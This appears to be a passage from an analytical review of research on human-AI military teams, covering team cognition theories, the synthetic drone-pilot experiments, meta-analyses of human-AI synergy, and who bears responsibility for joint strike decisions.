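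These models mostly describe how people respond to a machine, but co-learning also requires the machine to respond to people. An exception is Nikolaidis and colleagues' 2016 model of a person and a robot carrying a table together, which *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* lists as two-way, with 69 participants. But two partners turning a table can see at once whether they agree, while planners may never learn whether they judged a strike's civilian harm correctly.

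Maathuis and Cools would need to publish the strike-planning model's coefficients, time unit and code before researchers could test it. Researchers could then have officers work through several invented strikes with an AI system that learns between strikes. Every few minutes, they would ask the officers about trust and mental load, check whether the officer and the AI had the same picture of the mission, and record which decisions each was making. They could fit the model to data from half the teams and use it to predict the results of the other half.

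The model should be tested against a simpler one without mutual learning, with both predicting the same outcomes. If the simpler model did just as well, the co-learning loops would add nothing. Military lawyers would also need to assess each strike separately, because a model could predict an officer's trust perfectly and still produce a proportionality score that has little to do with the law.

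## Studying the team as one unit or as separate agents

The strike-planning model tracks the officer and the AI system separately, including the officer's mental load and the AI's competence. A researcher could instead score only the plan that the officer and AI produce together. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same team.

When researchers study the team as one unit, they measure its joint output, who sends what to whom and when, and how quickly the team recovers from a disruption such as a lost radio link. When they study the members as separate agents, they measure what each member knows and learns, how much each person trusts the system, and how heavy each person's workload is.

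If the relief convoy arrived two hours late, a team-level study might find that a warning about the flooded ford took 25 minutes to get from the lead vehicle to the drivers. An agent-level study might find that the lead vehicle's operator saw the warning at once but thought the software had already passed it on. The operator's mistaken belief would explain the delay that the team-level study located.

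### Where a team's thinking happens

Psychologists have mostly explained good teamwork by what the members know. In the simplest version, researchers test everyone separately and score how similar or accurate the answers are. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, call this composition, because the team's knowledge is the same kind of thing as a member's. In compilation, how knowledge is distributed among the members matters more than how similar it is. For example, a navigator knows the map, a photographer knows the camera, and each knows what to ask the other.

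DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 231 correlations from 65 studies. Teams whose knowledge was better organised in either sense tended to work together better, be more motivated and perform better. Knowledge still helped predict performance after they allowed for the team's behaviour and motivation. But these are correlations, and working together also builds shared knowledge, so they can't show how much the knowledge itself contributed.

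Nancy Cooke and colleagues proposed a rival theory in *Interactive team cognition* (2013). They hold that team cognition is an activity, not a property or product, that researchers should measure it at the team level, and that it can't be separated from its context. On this theory, a team notices, plans and decides *by* talking, texting and signalling, so a questionnaire that each member fills in alone misses most of the team's cognition.

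The Association for Psychological Science's *The Secret of Building Successful Teams* describes Cooke's example of an operating theatre. A surgeon, a nurse and an anaesthetist can work well together with very little shared knowledge, and there would be little point in having a team if all three knew exactly the same things. Their effectiveness may also rise and fall during a single operation.

That last argument works only against an extreme version of the knowledge view, since shared mental models need only be compatible. Good interaction also depends on knowledge. An anaesthetist who warns the surgeon about falling blood pressure, for example, has to know that the surgeon needs to hear it. The disagreement is more useful when treated as a question of what to measure and train. A unit should teach its members about each other's jobs if knowledge matters most, or have them practise together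 while someone disrupts the mission if interaction matters most.

Researchers haven't agreed on terms either. The review *Team cognition at a crossroad* (2021) found ten disconnected concepts of team cognition and noted the irony that researchers lack a shared understanding of it.

Cooke's group has at least made "interaction" measurable. In their simulated drone task, a good photograph requires three exchanges in order. The navigator sends information about the target, the pilot and photographer negotiate height and speed, and the photographer gives feedback on whether the picture is good. If these happen at times *I*, *N* and *F*, the coordination score is

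κ = (F − I) ÷ (F − N).

If the information arrives at 0 seconds, the negotiation happens at 60 and the feedback comes at 90, the score is 90 ÷ 30, or 3. If the pilot and photographer instead negotiate at 0 seconds, the information arrives at 60 and the feedback still comes at 90, the score is 30 ÷ 90, or about 0.33. Any score below 1 means that the exchanges happened out of order, but a higher score isn't necessarily better. κ is a score for the whole team, not for individual members.

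### Experiments with a synthetic pilot

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports the best-known experiments on this theory with an artificial teammate. The teammate was a software pilot that flew a drone and exchanged text messages with a human navigator and a human photographer. The Air Force Research Laboratory built the pilot to imitate human memory and attention, using about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. The US Navy's research office paid for the work.

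The researchers first tested what people expect from a computer pilot. All twenty teams had a human pilot in another room, but the researchers told half of them that the pilot was a computer. Those teams scored an average of 256 out of a possible 1,000, almost the same as the 259 scored by the other teams. Navigators and photographers who thought they were working with a computer rated the pilot as a better team member than those in the other group did. They also sent more suggestions (696 against 511). The researchers interpret this as a need to control the machine, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

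If the researchers had looked only at scores, they would have concluded that the label made no difference. But the deception may not have worked well. When the researchers asked afterwards whether people had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90% of those who had been told it was a computer said yes, though the question itself may have given them the idea.

In the main experiment, ten teams had the synthetic pilot, ten had an inexperienced human pilot, and ten had a researcher as pilot who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. Each team flew five 40-minute missions.

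| Average | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced human | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates sent in the team | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The synthetic pilot flew worse than the novices, yet its teams scored no worse overall. This is partly because pilots lost points for alarms and for straying off course, while the team score gave most weight to the rate of good photographs. The synthetic teams ranked last on the efficiency measure, which penalised time spent getting each picture.

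The journal version, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), says that synthetic teams did "as well" as the all-human control teams on missions. This claim is stronger than the data support. With ten teams of each kind, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. The observed difference was only about half a standard deviation, so the synthetic teams could have been moderately better or slightly worse. The synthetic teams' scores also fell between the first and last missions, while the experimenter's teams improved.

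The synthetic pilot averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple software partners, well above the novices' average in the later experiment, but only 608 with human partners. Technical trouble explains some of the drop, since the pilot stopped responding in four missions and the researchers had to estimate those scores. Still, a buyer who had seen only the tests with software partners would have expected the pilot to perform better than a human.

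According to the National Academies, the pilot could communicate in restricted language but failed at coordination. It didn't anticipate what its teammates needed, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. The people then adapted to the pilot's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole team. Researchers could not have discovered this by testing the pilot alone or by testing what the other two members knew before they started.

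Cooke and colleagues summarise the problem as too much "pulling" of information (asking for it) and too little "pushing" (offering it). Their counts are better evidence of too little pushing than of too much pulling. Synthetic teams repeated requests more often, but they asked about each other's status only about 5.5 times in the first mission, compared with 14.2 times in the novice teams. Unlike the synthetic teams, the other teams asked questions less often with practice, presumably because their members had learned to offer information before anyone asked.

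Results from the teams that included the trained experimenter suggest that one member who coordinates well can improve everyone else. The National Academies mention a similar result from mock resuscitation exercises, in which coaching on coordination improved teamwork, and propose that AI could do such coaching. However, the experimenter also flew better than the novices, so the experiment can't separate the effects of good coordination from those of good flying.

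The teams also faced "roadblocks", such as a new target mid-mission. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* reports that the synthetic teams changed less in how they communicated and flew as conditions changed, and overcame fewer roadblocks than the experimenter's teams. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review, suggests that human-only teams may not be this rigid. The drone experiment doesn't support that contrast very well, because the novice human teams also changed their communication little and overcame no more roadblocks than the synthetic teams.

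A current language model would interpret its teammates' messages far better than this pilot, which needed people to write in a set format. But it might still not warn the photographer at the right time unless asked. Repeating the experiment with such a model would show how much of the failure came from language and how much from coordination.

### Whether the team beats its best member

Researchers can also judge a team by comparing it with its members working alone. If an officer scores 70 on a task, the AI scores 80 and the team scores 76, the team scores 6 points higher than the officer and 4 lower than the AI. Researchers call an improvement over the person "augmentation" and an improvement over both the person and the AI "synergy".

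In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied this test to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed 370 results as Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone but 0.23 lower than the better of the human or the AI working alone. If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 0.23 shortfall would be a little over 2 points.

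The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Teams beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, with the same experimental design, people were correct 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%.

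Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so knowing when to distrust it mattered a great deal. Explanations and confidence displays made no significant difference on average, though they did in some of the military experiments on transparency.

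The results also varied by type of task. Teams scored 0.27 lower than their better member when choosing among set options. They scored 0.19 higher when creating something open-ended, such as text or an image, but there were few such results and the gain could be due to chance. A military staff does both when it drafts courses of action and then chooses between them.

#### Newer evidence with generative AI

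Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell 0.35 short of the better member. Excluding outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

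Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used to assess synergy. The rest, more than nine-tenths of the total, came from experiments that never measured the AI's performance alone, so they show that AI helped people but not whether people helped the AI. The automated method could also have introduced errors, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

The two analyses cover different experiments and their margins of error overlap, so the larger shortfall doesn't prove that teams are getting worse. But if AI systems keep improving faster than the people using them, more teams will be of the kind in which adding a person has tended to lower the score.

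One hopeful finding is that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. The newer analysis found a significant association between dividing the work and both augmentation and synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this result as exploratory, and other features of those experiments could explain it.

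#### How far the test applies to military teams

Testing whether a team performs better than its best member requires a score for each member working alone. This isn't possible for some military tasks, because no member can do them alone. For example, a drone pilot working without a photographer gets no photographs.

The test also assumes that someone knows in advance which member is better, but an enemy can change which member that is. In the invented figures below, the AI is excellent in familiar conditions and poor in unfamiliar ones.

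| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | 20% unfamiliar | 50% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| AI | 90 | 40 | 80 | 65 |
| Team | 78 | 68 | 76 | 73 |

The team performs worse than the AI alone in the laboratory, where a fifth of cases are unfamiliar. When the enemy raises that share to half, the same team outperforms both the AI and the human working alone. It can do this without being the best at either familiar or unfamiliar cases, as long as it is reasonably good at both.

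Average accuracy can mislead in another way. Suppose the AI alone makes 20 mistakes in 100 decisions, two of which kill civilians, while the team makes 24 mistakes, one of which kills civilians. The team fails the test, but most commanders should still prefer it. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about medical diagnosis and bail, and recommend measures that account for how serious each kind of error is. They also accept augmentation as a suitable measure where law or ethics rules out full automation.

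Armed forces still need to measure how the AI performs alone. If a person must approve every strike, comparing the AI's results with the team's shows how much that safeguard reduces accuracy and whether it prevents the errors it is supposed to prevent. DASH 3, the US Air Force planning experiment, scored the software's plans and people's plans but not plans they made together. The study of students choosing plans for uncrewed vehicles did not score students working without the AI.

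### Whether military research neglects what happens inside teams

Maathuis and Cools write that studies often take an external perspective, "treating human-AI teams as collective agents", and overlook the dynamics between members. They refer there to civilian work on medical diagnosis and manufacturing, two military papers and the US Army's workshops on systems engineering. They searched five years of literature but don't report how many studies they found or how many took each view.

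A good deal of military research contradicts the claim. The squad robot experiment measured what each person understood, the West Point study recorded each cadet's decisions, and interviewers asked F-16 pilots about their trust in collision avoidance. If anything, such studies contain too little about teams. The National Academies made nearly the opposite complaint, that research programmes focused on an AI system's independent performance generally fail to consider what it must do within a team.

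Some researchers have also connected the team and individual levels. In *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) used the drone task with a hidden person playing the autonomous pilot. Members of low-performing teams trusted the pilot less than members of medium- and high-performing teams did. This links members' trust to the team's results, although poor performance may have caused the distrust. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), including an Air Force researcher, studied how an agent's level of autonomy affects both mission performance and the way people and agents work together.

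Maathuis and Cools have a stronger case about the armed forces' own trials. The published DASH results cover speed, the number of solutions and their validity, but include almost nothing on what the operators understood or why they accepted a plan. Rebensky and colleagues also thought research needed to shift from how many agents one person can manage to how people and agents can work together effectively.

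Maathuis and Cools's claim seems to conflict with their criticism that co-learning research studies single agents, but the two are consistent if the neglected subject is the exchange between members. Researchers have many team scores and questionnaires, but much less evidence on how a change in one member alters what the others do, and whether that alters the result. The co-learning experiments illustrate this gap, since people understood their robot better but the team performed no better.

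### Who answers for a joint decision

A team score can't show who made a decision. Two headquarters could each get 76 out of 100 target assessments right, even if an officer in one studies every case and sometimes overrules the AI while an officer in the other approves whatever appears on the screen. If an assessment led to an unlawful strike, an investigator would have very different questions for the two officers.

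The National Academies hold that people are legally and morally responsible for their actions. Calling the AI a teammate doesn't change this, since software can't be punished or made to explain itself under oath. But it is harder to give the responsible person real control than to name them. The National Academies cite a NATO working group in which Boardman and Butcher set five conditions for meaningful control: freedom to choose, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour.

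All five concern a particular person at a particular moment, so only evidence about individual agents can establish them. An officer who had four seconds and no view of the source images fails at least two. It would be unfair to put all the blame on that officer when other people chose the pace, the staffing and the software. A commander who set up a process in which nobody could check a target properly should answer for that choice, even without having seen the target.

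Shared decisions can also obscure who is responsible. Maathuis and Cools want joint decisions to take into account the confidence of both the human and the AI. Suppose a staff did this by averaging the two and approved any strike with an average above 70%. An officer who is 60% confident that a strike is lawful would decline it if deciding alone. But if the AI is 90% confident, the average is 75% and the strike goes ahead. The officer can then blame the formula, while its designers can point out that an officer took part. A safer rule would let low AI confidence stop a strike but never let high AI confidence override the officer's refusal.

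People may also make the decision long before the event. In the US Air Force's IMPACT system, which Lyons and colleagues describe, an operator can change any part of a plan for several uncrewed vehicles, but the agents can also have authority to respond automatically to events agreed in advance. If a vehicle then responds to the wrong event, the record will contain no operator action from that moment. Investigators would need to know who agreed to the automatic response and what they knew about its limits.

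The team-level view is still useful for some kinds of responsibility. A state can owe reparation for an unlawful strike by its forces without anyone working out which member of the team made the mistake. Victims could wait years for that answer, and might never get it. To punish a person, however, a court has to establish what that person knew, intended and could have done.

An agent-level record also has gaps. In the Minab school strike, the staff and the software company reportedly each left the same check to the other. An investigation that examined either one alone might find people doing their own work properly, so it also needs to trace what passed between them and what each assumed.

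### Study designs that connect the two levels

The simplest improvement is to record the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision in every case, as the aircraft-identification experiments did, and to score the AI alone on the same cases. When there are only two options, as in the two-road example, the team's score is the AI's score plus the number of its errors the person corrects, minus the number of times the person rejects its correct advice.

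If the AI scores 80 and the team scores 76, the officer might have corrected 9 of the AI's 20 errors and wrongly rejected 13 of its 80 correct answers (80 + 9 − 13 = 76). Or the officer might have corrected none and wrongly rejected 4 (80 − 4 = 76). In the first case the officer has useful knowledge but intervenes too often, while in the second the officer adds nothing and should probably do a different part of the job.

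A more ambitious design would have officers switch AI partners. Twelve officers could each work with three AI systems, in random order and on several missions. Researchers could then estimate how much each officer and each system usually adds to a team's score. If the average score is 70, and one officer usually adds 5 and one system 3, that pair should score about 78. If they repeatedly score 72, something about the combination lowers their score by 6 points. Researchers could look for the cause in the pair's messages and in the predictions each made about the other.

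This design would also test the claim that a team's performance is more than the sum of individual performances. If the usual contributions of each officer and each system predicted nearly every pair's score, armed forces could choose people and software separately. Otherwise, it would be much more important to train and test them together, which the National Academies recommend.

Researchers can disrupt a team's work to see how a problem spreads through it. They could give new intelligence to only one member, measure how long it takes to reach whoever must act on it, and pause the mission to ask the others what they know. The National Academies suggest dividing the time a system needs to resolve uncertainty by the time available, aiming for a result well below 1. The same ratio would work for a whole team. If a team takes four minutes to confirm that a bridge is closed and its trucks will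 reach the turn-off in five, the ratio is 0.8, which leaves only one minute to handle another problem.

The disruption has to be noticeable. In the earlier drone experiment with human pilots, Cooke and colleagues cut communication links, but people largely failed to notice the breakdowns because they expected delays in text chat.

To find out whether distrust causes poor teamwork or results from it, researchers would need to measure both repeatedly. They could also change one directly, for example by telling a random half of the teams about a real weakness in the AI system. If people on those teams then checked its advice more carefully and the teams caught more errors, the researchers could trace the effect from one person's knowledge to the team's behaviour and then its score.

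Such studies need many teams, not just many people, because teammates affect each other's answers. If *n* people work in teams of *m* and their answers have a correlation of ρ within a team, they provide about as much information as

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent people. In the experiment on beliefs about the pilot, 40 navigators and photographers rated the pilot in pairs, and the analysis seems to have counted them as 40 independent people. If the correlation within pairs was 0.5, they were worth about 27. The difference in ratings was large enough that it would probably survive this correction, but a weaker result might not.

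Researchers could study responsibility in the same experiments with little extra work. After each decision, they could ask every team member separately who made it, who could have stopped it and who was meant to check the evidence, then compare the answers with the log. Teams that scored well but disagreed about who was meant to check the evidence would be worth investigating before they worked on real targets.
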